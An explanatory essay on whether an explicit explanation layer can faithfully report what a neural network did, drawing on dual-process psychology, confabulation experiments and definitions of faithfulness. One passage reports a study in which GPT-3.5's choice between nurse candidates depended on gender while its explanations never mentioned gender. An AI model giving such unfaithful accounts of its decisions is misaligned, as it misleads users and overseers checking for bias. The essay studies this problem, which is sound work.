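# Implicit processing with explicit explanation: can a separate layer truthfully explain what a neural network did?

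## Implicit and explicit processing

An implicit process is a computation that produces behaviour without any intermediate step a person could read as a statement. For example, someone can recognise a friend without being able to list the facial measurements that made recognition possible. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence, might reject a loan application after several million multiplications, and none of the intermediate numbers is labelled "income" or "debt" or anything similar. An explicit process uses rules, named concepts or sentences, so its steps can be written down. For example, a bank rejects an applicant because she owes more than half her yearly income and its rules forbid lending to anyone who does.

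People have both implicit and explicit processes, and since the 1990s researchers have built machines that pair them. One part acts, and another part, the explicit layer, puts the action into words. The pairing is attractive because networks are good at many things that nobody can write rules for, and people want reasons for what the networks do. Whether those reasons are worth having depends on where the explicit layer gets its information. It may report the process that produced the behaviour if it draws on that process, but otherwise it may make up a plausible story, which can still turn out to be true. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what caused the decision.

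### Two kinds of thinking

Experiments on reasoning led psychologists to a similar distinction. Their dual-process theory holds that there are two kinds of thought, one fast and automatic, the other slow and open to report. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and two colleagues gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports the results for two arguments with the same invalid form. 71% of participants accepted the one concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true, while 10% accepted the one concluding that some millionaires are not rich people. Belief also affected judgements of valid arguments, with 89% accepting one with a believable conclusion and 56% accepting one with an unbelievable conclusion.

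Results like these show that both logic and belief influence the answer, but Evans and Stanovich grant that two influences don't prove there are two processes. Their case rests on experiments in which participants reason under time pressure or while holding something else in memory. Logical accuracy then falls and belief has more influence. The errors are biased toward belief, whereas they would be random if the harder task simply made people guess. Evans and Stanovich say that brain imaging and correlations with measured intelligence also support two processes. They add that most people who answer correctly can describe the reasoning they used, while no participant they know of has given a bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

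They call the two kinds Type 1 and Type 2 and define them narrowly. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it uses little working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. A Type 2 process needs working memory and supports "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs while thinking through what would happen if it were true. In their theory, Type 1 supplies a default answer and Type 2 may then intervene. The psychologist Steven Sloman instead proposes that both run in parallel from the start and that any conflict is resolved afterwards.

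Evans and Stanovich treat everything else on the familiar lists (fast against slow, associative against rule-based, biased against correct) as a correlate that holds under some conditions and fails under others. They include consciousness among these correlates and write that both types of processing can have conscious and nonconscious aspects, so people may not be able to report even their deliberate thinking. Reporting a decision is also a separate task from making it. Wim De Neys's *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four functions of deliberation: response control, response generation, response justification, and regulation. Someone can therefore use deliberation to justify an answer they reached without it.

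### Two systems, two types or one continuum

Early versions of the theory made the bolder claim that two separate systems in the brain do the two kinds of thinking, an old one that humans share with animals and a newer, distinctively human one. These are the System 1 and System 2 of popular books. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned whether such theories were coherent and whether the evidence supported them. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later objected that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a strict two-system theory requires that 62 of them never occur. Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist predicts that the features align so perfectly. But they have dropped the System labels, because "System 1" lumps together many different automatic processes, from emotional regulation to overlearned habits.

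The dispute continued after the retreat to two types. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys, Evans and colleagues (2018) maintained that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy, whether or not other features correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature that correlates with no others yields no predictions, and they quoted their opponents' own papers describing Type 1 as fast and unconscious. The quotations are embarrassing, but the objection about predictions is weaker, since Evans and Stanovich do predict how time pressure and memory load will affect people's answers, and experiments support those predictions.

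Others hold that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree. Evans and Stanovich reply that effort and care vary continuously within Type 2 thinking, but that this variation does not remove the boundary between the two types. Kruglanski (2013), in *Only One?*, found their resulting model hard to distinguish from the single-process theory they opposed. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, argued that no good evidence settles whether the difference is one of degree, and that psychologists would gain nothing from settling it.

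Forst and Glöckner (2026) give the single-process view its most concrete form so far in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. They had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. In one task, Expert 1 (87% correct) recommends both stocks, Expert 2 (also 87%) recommends only A, and Experts 3 and 4 (76% and 60%) recommend only B. Someone who follows the most accurate expert who recommends only one stock picks A. Someone who counts recommendations picks B, by three to two. Someone who weights each expert by accuracy above chance narrowly picks A, by 0.37 to 0.36 (0.26 + 0.10), since Expert 1 adds equally to both.

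Those are explicit strategies, and a person could state any of them. Forst and Glöckner tested an alternative, a small network with a node for each expert and each stock. Each node has a number called its activation. Each expert node receives input according to that expert's accuracy. If an expert's forecast for a stock is favourable, the expert node and the stock node raise each other's activation, and if it is unfavourable, they lower it. All the activations update together in rounds until they stop changing, and the stock with the higher activation is chosen. The number of rounds predicts how long the person will take, and the final gap between the stocks' activations predicts how confident the person will be.

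Half the participants were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and the other half to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took longer (an average of 9.2 seconds vs. 5.6) and chose slightly better (91% correct vs. 87%). Yet the network best explained most people's behaviour in both groups (59% of participants overall), and the mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. If deliberation meant switching to step-by-step rules, more of the reflective group should have looked like rule-followers. However, the sample may have been too small to detect a shift in strategy. Forst and Glöckner also acknowledge that their instructions may not have triggered the qualitatively different processes that dual-process theorists propose, so those processes could still exist.

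Every strategy, even simply counting recommendations, matched about 80% or more of the choices. Because choices alone barely separated the strategies, Forst and Glöckner also used decision times and confidence ratings. The same problem arises when checking a participant's explanation against their choice. "I went with Expert 2" fits the choice of A, but a weighted sum and a settling network fit it equally well.

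### Symbols and numbers

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist, instead distinguishes implicit from explicit by the form in which knowledge is held. In a 1994 book, which he quotes in *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models*, he proposed that cognition runs on two levels whose knowledge overlaps substantially. The explicit level holds knowledge in symbolic form, and the implicit level holds it in subsymbolic form. A symbol is a discrete item that stands for something nameable and combines with other symbols according to rules, as words do in a sentence or "debt" and "income" do in a bank's lending rule. A subsymbolic representation is a set of numbers that don't individually have to stand for anything nameable.

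On this view, implicit knowledge is hard to report because of its format. Speed is a poor guide to whether processing is implicit, and Sun cites work in which intuition is slow and explicit thought is present from the start. He suggests that the two levels exist because they do better together than either would alone, and he built CLARION, a computer model of the mind with a neural level and a rule level, partly to show how. His distinction rests on whether a given piece of knowledge is held in readable form, so it applies to machines more easily than one based on human working memory, and it does not depend on the outcome of the debate over types and systems.

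The word "subsymbolic" goes back to a 1980s argument over connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple units. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), the programme's best-known critics, described connectionists as proposing to get intelligent behaviour without storing or manipulating structured symbolic expressions. They also complained that researchers learned what such networks could do mainly by building and trying them. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) defended the programme by arguing that the numbers in a network represent fine-grained features, below the level of the concepts that people consciously use to describe the task. He placed this level of description between symbolic models of thought and models of actual neurons.

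### Networks, layers and activations

In the stock-picking network a researcher decided in advance that one node would mean "Expert 2". Modern networks have no such labels inside. A neural network takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of a picture, the entries on a loan form) and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, with x for the input, W₁ for the table of weights in the first layer, b₁ for its constants and f for the simple function:

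h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on up to the output.

The list h₁ is the first layer's activation for this input, and h₂ is the second layer's. The weights come from training, in which a program compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure doesn't require any number inside the network to match a concept that people use.

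A language model is a network of this kind for text. It takes a passage, split into words and fragments of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating this to build up an answer. In a large model, each layer holds thousands of numbers for each token. When a user asks the model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation by the same procedure.

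Someone who can print all these numbers may still be unable to interpret them. Suppose a layer has two units that represent whether an animal is furry and whether it is large, and the trained network adds (1, 1) for furry and (1, −1) for large. A mouse then gives (1, 1), an elephant (1, −1) and a bear (2, 0). The first unit is 1 for both the mouse and the elephant, so its value alone is not enough to determine which fact holds. The two units together do encode both facts, since half the sum of their values gives furriness and half the difference gives size. Anyone who knows these formulas can interpret the layer, but training does not provide them.

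Researchers call such a state distributed because each fact is spread across many units, each of which helps represent many facts. Real networks are harder to interpret than the toy example. They have thousands of units per layer, and they may represent more features than they have units, which makes the features interfere with one another. If Smolensky was right about the fine grain, some of what they represent also has no matching word. Even with a key, reading a fact off the activation does not show that the decision depended on it, because the later layers may never use that fact.

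### Where an explanation can get its information

To compare different designs, let x be the input, h the internal states (all the activations between input and output), y the decision and z the explanation. The network produces its decision along the path x → h → y. The source of z limits what it can truthfully contain. The table lists five sources.

| Source of z | What z could report | What z could not report |
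|---|---|---|
| Rules that the system learned alongside the behaviour | The rule that applied, in cases where the rule helped to decide y; regularities in what has worked before | What the network weighed in cases where the network alone settled y; any skill that does not reduce to rules |
| The network's inputs and outputs, seen from outside | Which changes in x go with changes in y; a forecast of y for a new x | Which internal route led to y, wherever several routes give the same outputs |
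| Separate knowledge or human examples | Facts about the subject; reasons that people usually give for such a decision | Anything particular to this network: another network with the same x and y would get the same z |
| A stated layer on the path, so that x → named concepts → y | The concept values from which the system computed y | How those values came out of x; anything extra that the numbers carry beyond their names |
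| The internal states h | Facts that the network holds while it works, including some that never show in y | Without a further test, whether a fact in h affected y; facts that the translation from h into words loses |

A language model that explains its own answer may draw on several of these sources at once. The text it is continuing contains both x and its answer y. Its training text contained a very large number of human explanations, and this separate knowledge could let it compose a reason for almost anything. The activations that produce the explanation can also carry traces of the computation behind the answer. The wording of the explanation z does not show which of these sources it came from. To find out, an experimenter has to change one source, hold the others fixed and see whether z changes.

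## How people explain behaviour whose causes they cannot observe

For decades, psychologists have changed something that affects people's choices, such as the wording of a rule or the position of an item on a table, and then asked them to explain what they chose. If people based their explanations on observing the process that made the choice, the explanations should change when the cause does.

One of these experiments helped to start dual-process theory. Evans and Stanovich trace such theories to the 1970s and 1980s, citing two works, one of which is *Dual processes in reasoning?* (1975), by Peter Wason and Evans. The two processes in the title are one that makes a choice and one that explains it. Wason had been making strong claims about bias and irrationality since 1960, at a time when, according to *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, rationalist writing dominated the field.

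### Choosing cards and justifying the choice

The experiment used Wason's selection task. In a typical version, a participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show B, G, 3 and 7. The rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other", and the participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only a B paired with a number other than 3 would break it, so the right cards are B and 7. Many people choose B and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

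Adding a negation changes the rule to "If there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other." Only a B paired with a 3 would break this rule, so the right cards are B and 3. People again tend to choose B and 3, and this time they are correct. Evans called the tendency matching, because people pick the cards that the rule mentions whether or not it contains "not".

| Card | Needed for "if B, then 3"? | Needed for "if B, then not 3"? | Matching choice under both rules |
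|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes | Turn |
| G | No | No | Leave |
| 3 | No | Yes | Turn |
| 7 | Yes | No | Leave |

Participants worked on both kinds of rule and gave reasons for their choices. They typically chose to turn the 3 under both rules, correctly explaining with the negative rule that a B on the back would prove it false, but saying with the affirmative rule that a B would prove it true. Even people who had the negative rule first and explained their choice correctly went on to choose the 3 again for the affirmative rule, and justified it as a way to prove the rule true.

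Someone who chose the 3 in the first problem because they understood falsification should have chosen the 7 in the next one. Wason and Evans inferred that participants chose cards by matching both times but could not observe themselves doing so, and that a separate process then produced a justification that fitted the choice and the instructions. On this view, even when participants gave the correct reason for a correct choice, that reason had not caused the choice.

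However, the words "not a 3" may make it easy to picture the card that would break the rule, a B with a 3 on the back, so some people may really have reasoned their way to the right answer there and failed where that card was harder to picture. In a follow-up, Evans and Wason (1976) gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they received, and were generally confident in them. Those reasons cannot have produced the solution, because the experimenters supplied it. But anyone who is told that an answer is right will look for an argument in its favour, so the experiment doesn't show how often people find reasons for their own choices only after making them.

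### Causes that people leave out

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) extended the claim from logic puzzles to everyday judgements. In one study, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

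In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some had learned "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some were probably right, since about half of those who gave a target word would have given it without the cue. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports did not track the actual influence. For some target words nobody reported any influence, and for another, about 2.4 times as many students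 reported it as the cue had probably influenced.

People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact.

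Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found useless as a hint. All the people in this group said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

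Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also grant that the factor they manipulated may have been only one of several causes, so a participant who named something else may have named a more important one. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish.

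### Comparing participants with observers

People sometimes explain their own behaviour correctly, and a theory of where explanations come from has to account for this too. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people consult their beliefs about what usually causes what. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just have asked himself why people enjoy parties. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should be right and wrong in the same cases.

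Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Five details varied between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee during the interview, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could calculate each one's actual average effect. A group of observers who never saw a file answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

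The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that good credentials make someone seem intelligent, but they have no equally good theory of what makes a stranger seem flexible, and both groups were wrong about flexibility in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a person's report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard tests for privileged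 access, the ability to learn things about one's own processing that an outside observer of one's behaviour could not. Researchers have since applied the test to language models.

Each correlation rests on little data because it compares only five averages with five others. If we treat the five details as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, which excludes very few possible values. Averaging also hides differences between readers. If a woman minded clumsiness more than most people do and correctly said so, the comparison would have missed it. Critics soon argued that several of Nisbett's studies used inappropriate statistical tests and that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. When the critics reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that readers had some access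 to what had influenced them.

### Explaining choices that one did not make

The shoppers could see where the stockings lay, but the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients who could not access the relevant information when they spoke. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of their brains. Each half then received information only from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half could produce speech.

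In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. P.S. then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had no information about the snow, and it supplied a reason that connected the claw it had seen with the shovel it could see him pointing at. Gazzaniga named this function the interpreter and argued that it operates in everyone.

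The explanation about the shed is an example of confabulation, a sincere or fluent account that is false and does not draw on the process it describes. It is clearer evidence than the stocking study because the experimenters knew what the speaking half of the brain could and could not have seen. However, few people have had this operation, and in an intact brain the two halves share information. The case shows that someone can sincerely explain an action without knowing what prompted it, but not how often other people do this.

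Choice blindness experiments put people with intact brains in a similar position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed participants the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced in interviews afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

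Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as the dark hair of a woman they had rejected for a blonde. Those reasons cannot have come from the original decision. Others cited a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so their explanations drew on some information about the original choice. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations that followed a swap and those from trials without one. But the explanations were very short, averaging 38 characters after a swap and 33 without one, which left little room for a difference to appear.

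Johansson told the British Psychological Society (BPS) that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which many people still missed such changes after researchers had accounted for attention, engagement and social effects. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the samples, and had people sample their supposed choice again while explaining it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when bitter grapefruit replaced cinnamon-apple jam.

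A person who misses a swap has failed to remember which face she chose, which is different from not knowing why she chose it. She may have known her reasons at the time and forgotten them along with the face. But if she explains a choice she didn't make as fluently as one she did, nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether she remembers her reasons.

### The argument from these studies

The conclusion that people infer their reasons depends on several premises, which different experiments support:

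1. Something that participants did not mention affected their choice, such as the position of the stockings or a word pair they had memorised.
2. Participants nevertheless explained the choice readily and often confidently.
3. Explanations drawn from the process would have changed with its real causes. These explanations followed what sounded plausible, even when the plausible cause had no effect.
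4. Observers who had only a description of the situation gave much the same explanations.
5. The best explanation is that participants worked out their reasons from general beliefs about causes and from what they could see of the situation.

The agreement between participants and observers matters most when both are wrong, because participants who had observed the process would probably not have made the same mistake as the observers. When both are right, as they were about intelligence, participants could have observed the real cause while observers guessed it.

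Nisbett and Wilson claim that even people's correct reports come from beliefs about causes, but the evidence for that is much weaker. They acknowledge that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate. Showing that, they write, would require interrupting a process while it was happening, with participants who had been told to watch for it and coached in how to do so.

### When people can report accurately

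K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal reports as data* (1980) that people can report what they are attending to while it is still in working memory. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say the partial products, "144" and "720", as she reaches them. A report given just after a short task can also be good, because some of this material is still available. Reports become unreliable when the experimenter waits too long, asks about something the person never attended to, or asks for general reasons. In those cases people infer an answer. On this account, the shoppers gave poor answers because the interviewers asked them about an influence they had never noticed.

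Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know such intermediate results, but deny that this amounts to observing the process. They mention an acquaintance who said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, but this doesn't explain how he remembered that surname. They are right, but an explanation doesn't always need to describe the underlying process. For the multiplication, "144" and "720" are most of what anyone would want to know, and a listener can check that they add up to 864.

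Thinking aloud does not always show whether people's reasoning caused their choice. In the selection task, people who think aloud talk about the cards and what might be on their hidden sides, but they may be justifying cards that had already caught their attention. Eye-tracking studies found that participants mostly look at the cards they end up selecting. This seemed to support the suspicion, but people reasoning their way to a choice might look at the same cards. The question was still open in 2010, when Evans and Ball's *Do people reason on the Wason selection task* reanalysed the data from one of the eye-tracking studies.

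Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with swapped faces, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this guidance, participants detected 80% of the swaps, a large improvement. This rules out the idea that people lose all trace of their choice within seconds. It may be weaker evidence that people know their reasons, because dwelling on the moment of choice could simply help them remember the face.

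In philosophy, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection should reveal. A shopper may know that she chose the right-hand pair because it looked sheerer to her, without knowing that its position made it look that way. Her explanation would then be true but incomplete. The researchers could establish that position mattered only by comparing many shoppers, which no single shopper could do.

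People can also explain their own behaviour better than a stranger could when they know relevant private facts, such as their history, what they were paying attention to and what they were trying to do. The man at the party knows whether his worst enemies were there. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, with at least some accuracy, how heavily they weigh different kinds of evidence. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that these experts learned the weights in training and could probably have recited them before seeing any cases. They suggest asking a stockbroker what weights the stockbroker next door uses. If his answer predicts his own decisions as well as his description of his own weights does, that description is no evidence that he observed how he decided.

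The human evidence suggests that people infer some explanations of their own behaviour, probably including some of the true ones. An observer who knows the situation and shares their beliefs about causes can often infer the same explanations. The share of everyday explanations that people infer in this way is unknown, because most of the experiments were designed to find cases in which people would be wrong.

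## Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice were wrong about its cause. The women who said that good credentials had made an applicant seem intelligent were right, but so were observers who had never read her file. An explanation can therefore name the real cause even if whoever gave it did not learn of that cause from the process itself, so the two questions need separate answers.

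### Changing a factor to see whether it mattered

A factor mattered to a decision if changing it would have changed the decision. In symbols, factor F mattered if y(x′) ≠ y(x), where y(x) is the decision for input x and x′ is the same input with only F changed. An explanation is faithful about F if it names F as a cause exactly when F mattered. This definition applies to one factor at a time, so an explanation can be faithful about an applicant's income and unfaithful about her age.

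The answer also depends on what the factor changes to. An extra £10 of income might not reverse a refusal when an extra £10,000 would, so "income mattered" is shorthand for a claim about some range of incomes.

A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a researcher has to compare how often it gives each answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

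Matton and colleagues measure a factor's effect by how far the answer probabilities move when the factor changes. With p for the old probabilities and p′ for the new ones, the swap gives

Σ p′ ln(p′/p) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42,

where 0 would mean no movement at all. The full measure averages this over every alternative value of the factor. They then record how often the explanations imply that the factor mattered, which for gender is never. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two numbers across all the factors in it.

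Correlation is a lenient measure of faithfulness. Suppose a model mentions the strongest cause of its answers in 4% of its explanations, a cause half as strong in 2%, and an irrelevant factor in none. Its mentions are exactly proportional to the effects, so the correlation is 1, even though 96% of its explanations omit the strongest cause.

### Plausible, justified and complete explanations

Suppose a network refuses a loan to a woman who lives in a poor district and has just changed jobs, and would have accepted her if either fact had been different. She also owes more than half her yearly income, which breaks the bank's rule, but the network would have refused her even if she had no debt.

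| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Good reason for refusing? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She owes more than half her income" | No | Yes | Yes, under the bank's rule | No |
| "She lives in a poor district" | Yes, about the district | To some people | No | No, it omits the job change |
| A printout of every weight and activation | Yes, for anyone who could work out the causes from it | No, nobody can read it | No | Yes |

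The debt explanation justifies the refusal by giving a good reason for it, one that a lawyer who knew nothing about the network could have supplied. That could be enough to settle whether the bank may refuse her. But it's worse than no explanation for someone checking whether the network discriminates by district, because it directs attention away from the cause.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and complain that researchers often confuse it with faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words had affected the answer.

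They conclude that people's ratings of an explanation and their success in using it can't measure faithfulness. Comparing the explanation with the reasons a person would give can't measure it either, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision should contain bad reasons. Jingyi Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps its users reach their goals, as a third quality to measure separately.

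### Lucky guesses

If debt decides 80% of a network's refusals, a program that explains every refusal with "too much debt" is faithful about debt in 80% of them, even though it has no information about the network. The definition of faithfulness correctly counts those explanations as faithful because they name the cause, but it doesn't cover how the program arrived at them.

That requires a second comparison, between cases in which the process differs. Suppose the explanation z depends on the input x, the decision y and perhaps the internal states h: z = e(x, y, h). If changing h while holding x and y fixed never changes z, the explanation comes from x, y and background beliefs, no matter how often it is true. If z changes in step with the part of h that drove the decision, the explanation draws on the process. The debt program fails this test because it would give the same explanation even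 if someone retrained the network to ignore debt.

An explanation inferred from what usually causes a decision can be correct, and for routine cases it may be all that anyone needs. But such inferences go wrong when a system decides in an unusual way, and those are often the cases that people most want explained. Better evidence reduces the problem. An engineer who has changed a network's inputs thousands of times and recorded the results is also inferring, but her conclusions would have been different if the network had relied on something else.

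### Decisions with two sufficient causes

The simple definition needs revising when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant with bad credit. The bank refuses all women without checking their credit, and refuses men if their credit is bad. It therefore refused Alice because she is a woman. But the bank would also have refused her if she were a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. By the simple definition, then, neither factor mattered, and a faithful explanation could not include either one.

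This pattern is called preemption, in which one cause acts and stops another from acting. It differs from overdetermination, in which both causes act at once, as when two people fire fatal shots at the same moment. A better test for preemption changes one factor while keeping another fact as it actually was. In Alice's case, the test keeps fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, since none took place.

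| Change | Fact held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | None | The check runs and he fails it: refused |
| Bad credit to good | None | Refused |
| Woman to man | No failed check | Granted |
| Bad credit to good | No failed check | Refused |

Only the change of sex reverses the decision, so the test picks out the right cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) justifies holding facts fixed on the grounds that it keeps the imagined case as close as possible to the actual one. But the third row describes a man with bad credit whom the bank fails to catch, a case the bank's own procedure would never produce, so anyone using the test has to justify which facts they hold fixed.

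When an output is overdetermined, testing what caused it requires changing several factors together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty factors give 2²⁰, or just over a million, sets to try.

The same difficulty arises inside networks, where researchers look for causes by disabling one part at a time. If two parts can each produce the output, disabling either alone changes nothing. Some language models also contain backup parts that take over when a researcher disables the usual part. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) infers that the usual methods probably miss many more parts than people had expected, and that nobody knows how many or of what kind. So an explanation that names a factor may still be true even if changing that factor doesn't change the decision.

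### Networks that compute the same function differently

Consider a network that answers yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. It could compute whether at least one holds and whether both hold, and answer yes if at least one does but not both. Another network could compute whether only the first condition holds and whether only the second does, and answer yes in either case. The two networks always give the same answer. The explanation "It answered yes because the first condition held and the second did not" is equally faithful for both, but "It checked whether both conditions held" is true only of the first network.

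A claim of faithfulness therefore has to specify whether it concerns inputs or internal steps. Experiments on inputs and outputs can test claims about inputs, but they can't show which network produced the outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, that produce the same output probabilities for every input when read after a fixed delay. No number of such trials can tell the networks apart, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

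He and colleagues also derive how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. Let D* be the information per trial that the best available experiment provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, the available experiments cannot establish the claim. Otherwise, keeping the risk of a false claim to α takes at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. For example, with α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300 trials.

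Ordinary training also produces networks that behave alike but differ inside. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of chosen units with those from another sequence to see which units carried the running answer. The smallest set of units sufficient to carry it had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation based only on the networks' behaviour would be the same for all 30.

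Even when researchers can inspect a network's internals, more than one explanation may fit what it did. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a tiny network trained on the "exactly one" task in which different groups of neurons perfectly matched two different algorithms under the interventions researchers use to confirm such matches. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some ambiguity is unavoidable because one network can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. That doesn't resolve the case of the tiny network, where the two algorithms were rival answers to the same question. Either the usual test of a match is too lenient, or there is sometimes no single answer to which algorithm a network used.

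### Assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness with shortcuts. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind them, and the cases above make trouble for each.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The use of fidelity, the share of inputs on which a simpler model gives the same output as the network it is meant to explain, also rests on this assumption. But the two "exactly one" networks make the same decisions by different steps, so a method that described those steps correctly would explain the networks differently and be wrongly counted as unfaithful.

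Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers apply it by altering an input slightly and checking that the explanation stays the same when the decision does. Alice's bank is a counterexample because it refuses her and an otherwise identical man for different reasons, so an accurate explanation has to change even though the decision is the same.

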